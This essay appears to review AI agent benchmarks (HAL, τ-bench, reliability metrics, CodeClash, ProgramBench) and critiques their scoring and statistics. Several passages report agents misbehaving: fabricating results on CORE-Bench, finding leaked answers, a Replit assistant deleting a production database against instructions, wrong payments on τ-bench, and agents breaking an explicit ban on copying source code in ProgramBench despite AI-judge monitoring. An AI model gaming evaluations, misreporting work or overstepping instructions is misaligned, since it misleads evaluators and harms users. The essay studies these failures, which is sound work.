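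Instructions also affected the scores. AssistantBench's instructions say not to guess, and Opus 4.1 sometimes declined to answer even after finding the right information. The benchmark and the scaffold gave conflicting instructions about how to decline, so the scoring program treated some models' explanations as wrong answers. Opus 4.1 scored 7.3% on AssistantBench for $385, while o3 scored 38.8% for $15. For a buyer planning to use that scaffold, o3 is the better choice, but the gap is weak evidence about which model is better at searching the web.

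### Why the frontier is a convex hull

HAL draws the frontier as a convex hull, the shape of a string stretched tightly over the top of the points on the chart. Each straight segment represents random mixes of the two agents at its ends. "AI Agents That Matter" had already used such mixes to rule out weaker agents.

Three of the results that Kapoor and colleagues list for SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified Mini show the difference this makes:

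| Model | Solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46% | $163 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 50% | $248 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 54% | $259 |

No single agent in the study was both cheaper and more accurate than o4-mini at high effort. But giving 11% of the tasks to GPT-5 and the rest to o4-mini at low effort would cost the same $248 and solve more of them, about 53% on average. High-effort o4-mini is therefore below the hull and isn't part of HAL's frontier.

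The hull starts at zero cost and zero accuracy, because a buyer can always choose not to use an agent. Gemini was the cheapest agent on AssistantBench, scoring 2.6% for $2.18. For the same money, low-effort o4-mini could attempt about a quarter of the questions and score 6.6% overall, so Gemini isn't on the hull.

This way of drawing it suits a company with thousands of similar tasks, but someone with a single bug to fix has to choose one agent.

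### More reasoning, dearer browsing

The researchers ran four models with both less and more reasoning, which gave 36 comparisons across different benchmarks and scaffolds. More reasoning led to equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. At least four of those were ties, so accuracy fell in fewer than half of the comparisons. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result in claiming that more reasoning reduced accuracy in the majority of runs.

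For the Claude models, "high" reasoning meant a budget of 4,096 tokens, about an eighth of Opus 4.1's maximum response length. OpenAI doesn't disclose what its settings mean. Most comparisons also relied on single runs, and chance would produce a fairly even split like this one if the extra reasoning had no effect. The result is reasonable evidence that a little more reasoning didn't reliably help these agents, but almost no evidence about the effect of much larger budgets.

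On Online Mind2Web, one agent cost nine times as much as another and scored about two points lower. Kapoor and colleagues give this as an example of how much the scaffold matters, but the two agents also used different models. The full set of results separates the two effects:

| Model | SeeAct scaffold | Browser-Use scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 42.3% for $171 | 32.0% for $736 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36.7% for $246 | 40.0% for $1,577 |

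Browser-Use cost several times more than SeeAct with both Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. It scored slightly higher than SeeAct with Sonnet 4 and much lower with GPT-5. The researchers conclude that Claude models do better with Browser-Use and OpenAI models with SeeAct, but GPT-4.1 is an exception, scoring 36.3% with Browser-Use and 30.3% with SeeAct.

The group also built an all-purpose scaffold and compared it with specialised ones. CORE-Agent beat the all-purpose scaffold in nine of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench, and SWE-agent beat it in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench. Some of these gaps probably come from faults in the set-up. For example, o3 solved 46% of the SWE-bench tasks in SWE-agent but none in the all-purpose scaffold, where the run cost $586.

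### What the agents did

The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, too much for people to read. The researchers used Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search logs for behaviour that fits a written description. They had GPT-5 read 2,184 runs from four benchmarks and checked samples of its flags by hand. Between 87% and 100% of the flags they checked were correct, but they didn't measure how much GPT-5 missed. Their checks also covered flags about whether agents followed instructions and verified answers, while the more striking findings are about cheating.

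In eight AssistantBench runs, the agent found the official answer online, either in the benchmark's public data on Hugging Face or in a research paper. One question asked which restaurant open at 11 pm on Wednesdays was closest to a state park in Connecticut. The agent found the question and its answer, McDonald's, and noted that the data seemed to be for testing AI systems. It then planned another search to check that the restaurant was open at that time.

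The paper's abstract describes agents "searching for the benchmark on HuggingFace instead of solving a task". The paper's three examples are milder. The agents seem to have come across the answers while researching the question, and in two cases they carried on without using them.

Other agents invented results. On CORE-Bench, DeepSeek V3 couldn't get a paper's code to run, so it put made-up values in the file. o4-mini couldn't finish a set of simulations and guessed the answers from how such methods usually perform. On SciCode, Gemini was supposed to calculate a grid of numbers but returned all zeros.

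On τ-bench's simulated airline desk, Opus 4.1 bought a ticket with the wrong credit card and couldn't reverse the payment. In another run it charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. Most benchmarks give such a run a zero, the same score they give an agent that does nothing, although a customer would much prefer the agent that does nothing. The paper claims that agents "often" take such harmful actions, but it lists eight examples and doesn't report how often they occurred.

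All eight examples come from an agent in τ-bench's official code, which was written by a team that included Yao and Narasimhan. The agent showed the model worked examples before each task, and the group found, using Docent, that some of these came from the test set. The group had already spent about $1,000 on the runs and had to discard all the scores. The booking mistakes are still worth knowing about, because seeing test examples was more likely to help the agent than to harm it.

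Many failures also had little to do with the model. More than half of the failed AssistantBench runs appear to have ended because the browser or scaffold crashed. On AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench, agents ran into a problem outside the model, such as a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

After adjusting for the model, the task and other behaviour, the researchers found that agents that checked their own work had 1.87 times the odds of success. They label this result "causal inference", which is too strong. An agent close to a solution has more to check, so the success may partly explain the checking.

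The group encrypts the logs it publishes to keep web crawlers from copying the benchmark's answers into training data. It also publishes a script that decrypts the logs.

### A checklist for benchmark developers

Reading logs reveals faults only after someone has paid for the runs. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) proposed checking for faults while building the benchmark. Researchers at the University of Illinois led the work, and Kapoor was a co-author.

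Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist mainly covers two kinds of validity. A benchmark has task validity if agents with the ability that the developers want to measure can solve its tasks, and agents without it cannot. WebArena's posting limit violated this by blocking capable agents. A benchmark has outcome validity if its scoring program correctly determines whether the agent solved the task. SWE-bench's weaker tests fail to do this. The checklist also covers reporting, such as whether developers publish their code and estimate the uncertainty in their results.

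Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and none met every reporting standard. The researchers then measured the effect of several faults, including some in CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark they were revising:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Airline | Doing nothing counts as success on deliberately impossible requests | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
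| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not their arrangement | Correctness overstated by about 31 points |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked AI judge | Scores overstated by 1.4–5.2% |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Changes to websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score understated by 28 points |
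| CVE-Bench | Agents can trigger the success check without a real attack | Scores overstated by 33 points |

The paper describes all of these figures as errors in estimating agents' performance, but the first two rows show the score that a useless or dishonest agent could get. They don't mean that real agents' scores were 38 or 100 points too high. The KernelBench, OSWorld and CVE-Bench figures do measure errors in real agents' results.

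Kapoor and colleagues say they chose benchmarks with high validity for HAL and cite the checklist paper in support, but HAL includes the airline tasks affected by the τ-bench fault. The best agents on the leaderboard score 56% on these tasks, only 18 percentage points more than an agent that ignores every customer. The researchers acknowledge that a newer version of τ-bench fixes several known problems.

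The checklist gives one point for each item, so a benchmark can score well even if a single fault ruins it. SWE-Lancer, for example, loses only one point for its exposed tests. The checklist is therefore more useful for finding faults than for ranking benchmarks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses it this way to review its own new benchmark, and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as the main gap.

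### Fifty tasks

To save money, HAL uses a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified's 500. *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, the leaderboard page for this sample, gives a top score of 72%, or 36 tasks, from a single run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in SWE-agent. If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If an agent solves 72% of 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 12 points, so its success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 84%. With all 500 tasks, the margin would be about four points. Most gaps between neighbouring agents on this leaderboard are far smaller than 12 points.

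In two SWE-agent runs on the same 50 tasks, Opus 4.1 scored 54% at a cost of $1,790 and 68% at a cost of $913. The paper reports only the 54% run. If it had reported the other, Opus 4.1 would have had the study's highest score on this benchmark, and therefore a place on the frontier. The benchmark's own page gives the average, 61%, but Princeton's SAgE group lists the better score on the leaderboard's front page. Showing the best run favours agents that have had more attempts.

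HAL's cost figures are also uncertain. SWE-agent uses caching, which lets a model provider charge less for text it has recently processed. HAL's figures leave out this discount, so they overstate what SWE-agent costs.

### The price of independent testing

Larger samples and repeated runs would make the scores more precise, but few academic groups can pay for them. Testing Opus 4.1 once on all 500 Verified tasks would cost between $9,000 and $18,000 before any caching discount, at the rates of its two runs. The group never ran Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because it expected to pay about $20,000, half the cost of the whole study. It tested Claude Sonnet 4 instead, in four runs that cost a total of about $3,760.

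Independent testers also depend on the companies they test. Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month, even for customers in its highest tier, and larger evaluations needed special approval.

Kapoor and colleagues planned to maintain HAL for two years and keep adding new models. It has grown to 26,597 rollouts, but the SAgE group has now paused adding models. The group says it is concentrating on measuring reliability, and doesn't mention cost. The newest model among the top results on the front page is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so HAL is no longer much help to someone choosing an agent.

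The pause shows how hard it is for outsiders to keep up with AI companies, though it isn't evidence that the group ran out of money. The $40,000 paid for evaluations of models that newer ones soon replaced. Most were run only once, and several used small samples. Keeping a leaderboard current means paying for new runs with each round of releases and having engineers maintain the harness. This is routine work for a company but an odd use of a research group's time, even if the group has several funders and free credits from OpenAI and Google.

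HAL's harness is free for others to use, and *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, a separate project, also reports quality and cost for complete agent systems. Running the evaluations still costs money, though, and the companies selling the models can most easily afford it.

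## Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

τ-bench, the source of HAL's airline tasks, tests whether an agent can do a job every time as well as whether it can do it at all. Yao, Narasimhan and colleagues created it at Sierra in 2024. The original version has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*.

In each task, a language model plays a customer with a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The agent must find out what the customer wants, use a set of tools to look up and change records, and follow a written policy that may forbid what the customer asks for. At the end, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state, so an agent that promises a refund but never issues it fails.

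Since the customer is also a program, researchers can repeat a task as often as they like. τ-bench introduced a score for this, pass^k, which is the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent makes n attempts and c of them succeed, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

An agent that fixes the Sphinx bug in two of five attempts has a pass@2 of 0.7. Its pass^2 is 0.1, because only one of the ten possible pairs of attempts contains two successes.

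If an agent has a 90% chance of solving every task on each attempt, its chance of solving a task on all of eight independent attempts, called pass^8, is only 43% (0.9⁸). Another agent might always solve nine tasks in ten and always fail the tenth. Its accuracy is also 90%, but its pass^8 is 90% too, and a company could use it fairly safely by sending the tenth kind of task to a person.

### Mistakes in τ-bench's answer key

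Repeating a task doesn't help if the official answer is wrong. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong expected results and ambiguous instructions. Princeton University's *Benchmark*, which describes the cleaned set of 26 tasks, adds that some customers make requests that are impossible because the dates have passed. HAL's best airline score of 56% is harder to interpret because only 52% of the tasks were sound.

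Later versions had errors too. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation that also covers telecom customers, repaired the invalid tasks it found. The strongest models then scored much higher on those tasks, which had been impossible to pass before. *J-tau* also corrected a scoring flaw that had inflated some other models' results. τ-bench's maintainers released corrected tasks in March 2026 and now mark the original as outdated.

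### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Pass^k measures only one kind of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial machinery, and found four concerns that kept coming up. They turned these into twelve metrics for agents, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
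|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether runs cost about the same in money, time and calls |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool names change |
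| | Wording | Accuracy when the instructions are rephrased |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| | Harm severity | How minor the violations were when they happened |

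Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. The Princeton researchers say they can't yet apply that definition to agents. Nobody has listed the conditions an agent will meet, and it isn't always clear what counts as a failure, since an agent may reach the right result by breaking a rule. The researchers present their metrics as a first working version.

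### The corrected consistency formula

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

$$(2p - 1)^2$$

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs on a task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36, for that task. Three successes give 0.04, and five or none give 1. The overall score is the average over all tasks.

The preprint of February 2026 used a different formula, which divided an estimate of the variance between runs by p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. For four successes in five runs, the estimated variance is 0.2 and p(1 − p) is 0.16, so the score is −0.25, which the software raised to zero. Every task with mixed results therefore scored zero, whether the agent had succeeded once or four times. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the version published at ICML, a machine learning conference, corrects it.

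Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say in *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, that they designed the metrics so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically raise them, but the corrected formula doesn't have that property. An agent with 95% accuracy can't have an outcome consistency below 0.81, however its failures are spread, while an agent with 50% accuracy can score zero. Very weak agents also score well, because they fail the same tasks every time.

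In Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the most accurate agents and the least accurate one have more consistent outcomes than those in between. The four agents with accuracy above 74% have outcome consistency between 0.81 and 0.87, the ten in the middle score between 0.55 and 0.73, and the worst agent, which solves 16.7% of its tasks, scores 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues report that small models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because large models have more ways to solve a task. Some of the small models' consistency could also come from failing the same tasks every time.

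### Confidence

An agent that knows when it has probably failed can ask for help. To measure this, the researchers asked each agent, after it had finished a task, how confident it was that its answer was correct. The Brier score compares this confidence c with the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, over T tasks:

$$1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose two agents each solve 70% of their tasks. The first always states 70% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to check, and its Brier score is 0.79 (higher is better here). The second states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong, and scores 0.97. A company could accept the second agent's confident answers and have people check the rest.

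The Brier score depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a score equal to its accuracy, so a more accurate agent can score higher without being any better at identifying its own mistakes.

### Why safety has its own score

In July 2025 a coding assistant made by the company Replit deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. An accuracy score treats that like any other failure. Rabanser and colleagues instead had GPT-4o read the agents' logs, flag broken rules and rate the damage. Each task with a violation gets the weight of its worst one: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The safety score is

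$$1 - (\text{share of tasks with a violation}) \times (\text{average weight of those violations})$$

If an agent breaks a rule in 10 of 100 tasks, and the average weight is 0.35, it scores 1 − 0.1 × 0.35 = 0.965.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because the researchers worried that good results elsewhere would hide a rare disaster. That is a sound reason, but the safety score can hide one too. An agent that destroys one database in 100 tasks and otherwise behaves perfectly scores 0.99 on safety, the same as an agent with four trivial violations. Anyone choosing an agent for work with valuable data would need to see the list of severe violations as well as the score.

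### Fifteen models, five runs per task

The ICML version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers used the 26 clean airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 questions from GAIA, which require web searches, files and code. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

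For the robustness tests, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and missing words. The researchers also changed data formats, for example from 14:00 to 2:00 PM, and made some tool calls fail.

The team also had to fix the GAIA set-up. The agents could open a folder that contained the official answers, and file names revealed which benchmark they were taking. Some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the answers. The team removed the answers and the benchmark's name, and blocked the common online copies.

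### Small gains, unevenly spread

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose substantially over 24 months but reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

Every model remained inconsistent. Even the best outcome consistency on the tracker, 0.87, means that on between 14% and 20% of tasks, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. This may not matter much when the actions are only searches, but the metrics for action types and order count a lookup and a cancellation equally. Cuadron and colleagues found that each additional mistake in a step that changes something, such as a booking, cut the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks.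 A cut that large would lower a 90% chance of success to 42%.

When the instructions were reworded, agents on the tracker lost between 4% and 24% of their normal accuracy, depending on the agent. Princeton's CITP used the preprint's results to tell officials that agents "break under minor input variations", which is fair for the worst agents but too strong for the best. The reworded instructions also weren't always equivalent to the originals. One example in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version names Paris, which makes the task easier. Other versions may have lost details that the agent needed. The only check the paper describes removed versions shorter than ten characters.

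The researchers say that agents handle technical faults gracefully, since most fault scores are close to 1, but the test was mild. According to the published code outline, a fault occurs in 20% of calls, and the testing software retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. An error therefore reaches the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

Calibration improved clearly, especially in Claude models, though every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it fell for some of the newest models. Even on τ-bench, only Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 had confidence scores that helped much in deciding which answers to accept.

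Errors in τ-bench's answer key caused some of the apparent overconfidence, because an agent that solves a task and reports success looks overconfident if it is marked wrong. When the researchers used only the 26 error-free tasks instead of all 50, accuracy and calibration rose for most agents, but consistency didn't reliably improve.

The newest models also broke fewer rules. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation. The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but nine of the 15 agents on the tracker score below 0.5 on harm severity, meaning their average violation was slightly worse than medium.

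### Would better accuracy be enough?

The researchers reject the objection that agents will automatically become reliable as they improve. They agree that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but point out that today's agents are far from perfect accuracy. Two agents with equal accuracy can still fail in very different ways, as the example of the two 90% agents shows.

The tracker's data support the objection more than this reply suggests. Ranking the 15 agents by accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by overall reliability, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. The separate metrics are more informative than the overall score. For example, two agents each solve about 50% of their tasks, but their outcome consistency scores are 0.55 and 0.67.

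How accurate an agent needs to be depends on the job. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think agents working on their own where mistakes are serious need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before unpredictable failures stop mattering, and they doubt agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

They also admit that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in the preprint continued in a straight line, agents would be perfectly reliable in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

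By that reasoning, accuracy and reliability should be compared by how much each one's shortfall from a perfect score has shrunk. The lowest-ranked agent on the tracker fails 83% of its tasks and the highest-ranked fails 25%, a 3.3-fold reduction. Overall reliability rises from 0.69 to 0.87, which reduces its shortfall by a factor of 2.4. Reliability still lags, but by less than in the raw scores. Robustness accounts for part of the difference, because even weak agents scored at least 0.84 on it and had little room to improve.

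### When variety is useful

Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming agent that gives the same ideas every time is of little use, and an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that stops a more rigid one. The researchers acknowledge this and say users can weight each metric as they like or leave it out. That is sensible advice for a buyer, but it makes the overall ranking less meaningful, because it uses the same weights for everyone. For most customer-service and coding work, consistent outcomes matter much more than a consistent order of steps.

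### Coding agents and newer models

Neither GAIA nor τ-bench is a coding benchmark, and the researchers used only one scaffold for each. A coding agent can often run a project's tests and correct its mistakes, while a customer-service agent can't correct a refund that has already gone through. The results may therefore understate how reliable coding agents are.

Coding agents seem to have had the same problem in 2024. Across repeated runs on SWE-bench Lite, SWE-agent's overall score stayed nearly the same while the set of bugs it solved kept changing.

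More recent coding results suggest faster gains. Kimi K3's accuracy of at least 96% on SWE-Bench Pro V2 means its outcome consistency there is at least about 0.85, close to the best score on Princeton University's tracker. Neither figure measures how well the agent would handle reworded bug reports, or whether it could identify its incorrect fixes. The tracker's newest model dates from May 2026, and Rabanser and colleagues plan to test Claude Code and Codex next.

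## CodeClash and ProgramBench: goals and whole programs

A SWE-bench task tells the agent which bug to fix, and the agent never has to work on the same code again. Professional developers spend years on a project and often decide what to change next. The SWE-bench team has since built two benchmarks that are closer to this work. In CodeClash, released in November 2025, agents maintain programs that compete against each other. In ProgramBench, released in May 2026, an agent rebuilds a whole program without seeing its code.

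By then the team was spread across several institutions. CodeClash lists researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Cornell and the Technical University of Munich. ProgramBench lists John Yang, Kilian Lieret and Ofir Press at Meta and has no Princeton affiliation, although SWE-bench's website presents both benchmarks as the team's own. Meta also makes language models, but ProgramBench's launch comparison included none of them.

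### A round of CodeClash

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) had eight models compete in six programming games, called arenas, by writing programs that play them. In BattleSnake, the programs steer snakes around a grid to keep them alive. In RoboCode they control tanks, and in another arena they play poker.

A tournament between two models has 15 rounds. In each round, each agent gets up to 30 turns to edit its own code, using the minimal mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The arena then runs the two programs against each other and copies the logs into both agents' folders. Between rounds, an agent keeps only what it has saved in its files, and it can't see its opponent's code. The prompt suggests analysing the logs and testing changes, but the agent decides what to do.

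The program with the higher score wins the round, and an agent that submits an invalid program loses it. The agent that wins more rounds wins the tournament, and a tie goes to the agent with the most recent win. Every pair of models played ten tournaments in each arena, for 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds in total.

The researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. In the standard formula, a player with rating A beats one with rating B with probability

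$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(B - A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Chess ratings change after every game, which makes them depend on the order of play. Yang and colleagues instead looked for the set of ratings that best fitted all the results at once.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 1389, followed by GPT-5 (1360) and o3 (1343). Claude Sonnet 4 was fourth with 1223, and Qwen3-Coder came last with 952. The order depended a lot on the game. In poker, Sonnet 4.5 came fourth, 351 points behind GPT-5.

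### Messy code that still wins

Agents in CodeClash kept adding files at an almost steady rate, whereas most projects gain files quickly at first and then slow down. Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament on average, GPT-5 created 21, and o3 created fewer than five. Sonnet 4.5 never reused 18 of its files after the round in which it made them. Folders filled up with files such as `analyze_round_13_v2.py`.

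CodeClash concludes that models struggle to keep a codebase maintainable. The code was untidy, but it's not clear that this hurt the models' results, since the top three included the two models with the messiest code and one of those with the tidiest. Leftover scripts do little harm in a small program that nobody needs after round 15. A longer tournament with larger programs would better test whether the clutter eventually hinders an agent.

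Agents also made poor use of the logs. GPT-5 judged the runs for this part of the study, and three of the researchers checked its judgements on 100 of them. For every model outside the Claude family, more than 65% of rounds contained edits that neither the logs nor the agent's own tests supported. In BattleSnake, Sonnet 4.5 gave an unsupported reason for a loss in 46% of rounds, often after reading only the first lines of a log. It tested its changes in 56% of rounds, while o3 did so in about 20%. Yet o3 came third overall, so careful testing doesn't explain the ranking well.

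Agents rarely recovered after losing a round. Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those after a loss, and o3's win rate fell from 65% to 26%. Yang and colleagues see this as an inability to rethink a failed strategy. But part of the drop must have a simpler cause. Programs carry over from round to round, so an agent that has just lost is probably facing a better program and is likely to lose again, even if it adapts reasonably well.

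### Against human programmers

Sonnet 4.5 also played 150 rounds of RobotRumble, another arena, against a strong human-written program and won none of them.

One opponent in one game is a narrow comparison, so a revised version of the paper adds two ladders of human-written programs. The RobotRumble ladder has 58 programs, and the ladder for Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer, has 264. A model starts against the weakest program and plays seven rounds against each opponent. To move up, it must win most of the rounds, including the last one.

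No model reached the top, but the paper is confusing about how far they got. It calls GPT-5 mini's results the best, at rank 57 in RobotRumble and 260 in Core War. That looks like a mistake, because GPT-5 mini came last of the eight models in Core War, and the paper says the ladders broadly agree with the main ranking. They agree only if rank 1 is the strongest human program. In that case, Sonnet 4.5 did best in RobotRumble, beating the 16 weakest programs, and GPT-5 did best in Core War, beating the 64 weakest, which is about a quarter of the human programs in each game.

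The last-round rule makes the models look somewhat worse than they were, since most of their runs ended under that rule rather than because they had lost most of the rounds. The scaffold seems to have mattered little, as replacing mini-SWE-agent with the fuller SWE-agent changed the results by at most two ranks. But all eight models date from 2025, so the gap may be much smaller now.

CodeClash avoids several faults of issue-based tests. It has no hidden unit tests that might reject a good solution because of a function's name, and no official fix for an agent to find. It also has no maximum score, because one program can always beat another. Yang told Snorkel AI that he still likes it for this reason, although it hasn't caught on as much as ProgramBench.

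An Elo rating only compares models with each other, so the human ladders are more informative about what a model can do. CodeClash's goals are much clearer than the paper's examples from real companies, such as keeping more users. An agent gets an exact score and detailed logs after every round, which few product teams get.

### Rebuilding a program from the outside

In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) give an agent a finished program and its documentation and ask it to write new code that behaves the same way. The agent can run the program freely, but file permissions stop it from reading or decompiling the executable. It has no source code or internet access and must submit within six hours and 1,000 steps. It chooses the programming language and the structure of the code.

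ProgramBench has 200 programs to rebuild, including the SQLite database, the PHP interpreter and FFmpeg, which converts video and audio. The median original program has 8,635 lines of code, while the median SWE-bench fix changes about 15.

The researchers used a coding agent to write the tests and let it see the original source code. The agent ran the program with many inputs and recorded the results. A test might check that a command prints specific words or creates a specific file. The agent also measured which lines of the original code its tests had run, and wrote more tests to reach the others. The team then discarded every test that the original program failed or that a dummy program passed.

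This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program. In a sample of 100 projects, these tests ran 79.7% of the original code on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. They check only what the program does, so an agent can name and organise its code however it likes.

### Why every model scored zero

None of the nine models tested at launch completely rebuilt any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

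The scoring rule explains much of this, because a task counts as failed if even one of its hundreds of tests fails. If a rebuilt program had a 99% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests, it would pass all of them only 0.04% of the time. At 99.9% per test, that rises to 46%. Real tests aren't independent, but the example shows how a score can stay at zero while models improve substantially.

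Some models also did little work. GPT-5.4 used a median of 17 commands per task and typically wrote almost all its code in one go. Agents stopped on their own in 98.1% of runs, so the time and step limits rarely cut them off. A scaffold that made them continue testing might have produced better results.

A third explanation is that some tasks may be unfair. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, an essay from shortly after the launch, gives the example of seqtk, a tool for analysing genetic sequences. The tests cover two commands, `hrum` and `kfreq`, that aren't in the documentation given to the agent. Yang and colleagues had checked all 200 tasks and found no tests of undocumented commands, so they seem to have missed these. SWE-bench had the same fault, but it is probably less common in ProgramBench because an agent can discover most behaviour by running the program.

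ProgramBench doesn't include a human comparison, and Yang says in the essay that he couldn't rebuild FFmpeg in a month. A score of 0% therefore doesn't show that models are worse at rebuilding programs than human programmers would be with the same six hours.

### Scores since the launch

The zero score lasted about a week, until Lieret (2026) announced on 12 May 2026 that GPT-5.5 had solved the first task at two reasoning settings, once in C and once in Python. The program was cmatrix, which fills a terminal with falling characters and is one of the easiest in the set. According to BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 failed at its default setting, in a run that cost $1.04. At the "high" setting, the run cost $3.17, and the model tried more than 40 combinations of the program's options and passed every test. Whether the same model scored zero could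 therefore depend on its reasoning setting.

The next day, Doroshenko (2026) listed GPT-5.5 in *AI Benchmark Digest* at 0.5%, or one task in 200, though it had passed at least 95% of the tests on 13.5% of the tasks. Newer models have probably fully solved some of those near misses. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives that model 7.0%, or 14 tasks, which put it third among 66 models. Yang guessed in the Snorkel AI interview that a model would reach 80% in a year or a year and a half. Scores so far are well below that, but an all-or-nothing score can rise quickly once models make only a few mistakes per program.

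Some published scores may come from a different model than the one named. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, passed some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 as a safety measure, and did so 100% of the time on ProgramBench. This may be because the benchmark's prompt describes the task as reverse engineering, a common step in hacking.

### What happened with internet access

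The ProgramBench team at first wanted agents to have internet access, as programmers normally do. In one early trial, Claude Opus 4.5 identified a program's source project from its help text and downloaded the code from GitHub.

The team then ran four models with full internet access. The instructions banned looking up the source code or submitting the original program in disguise, and threatened to post cheating runs on an "online wall of shame". Nine AI judges, three each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, separately read the full list of commands from each run. The team counted a run as cheating if at least five judges found a violation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated in 36% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 21%, Gemini 3 Flash in 20% and GPT-5 mini in 1%.

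In most of the violations, agents looked up the project's source code. Some copied it from GitHub, and others installed the project through a package manager and read its files.

The judges disagreed on 40–57% of the tasks for the three stronger models. In one run, Sonnet 4.6 read the code of third-party libraries that the target program used, but not the program's own code. Five judges called this cheating and four didn't. In another, it read a project's public documentation online, and four of the nine judges called that cheating. These disagreements make the exact percentages uncertain, especially for Opus 4.6, which had many split votes. Sonnet 4.6's figure is more certain because the judges were often unanimous about its runs.

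The experiment shows that a clear ban didn't stop capable agents from taking shortcuts, and that testers can't rely on AI judges to catch them all. Yang and colleagues responded by blocking the internet completely, but even this may not be enough. Ehrenberg (2026) mentions in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* that the ProgramBench team has since described agents exploiting the benchmark while offline.

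### Programs that models have already read

Even with the internet blocked, a model can use what it learned in training. ProgramBench's programs are all open source, and models were almost certainly trained on the code of famous ones such as SQLite. Press (2026) argues that this doesn't invalidate the benchmark, because scores near zero at launch show that models hadn't memorised the answers. These scores do show that models couldn't reproduce a whole working program. But a model could still have memorised how SQLite handles an unusual command, and a score that stays at zero until every test passes wouldn't reflect that benefit.

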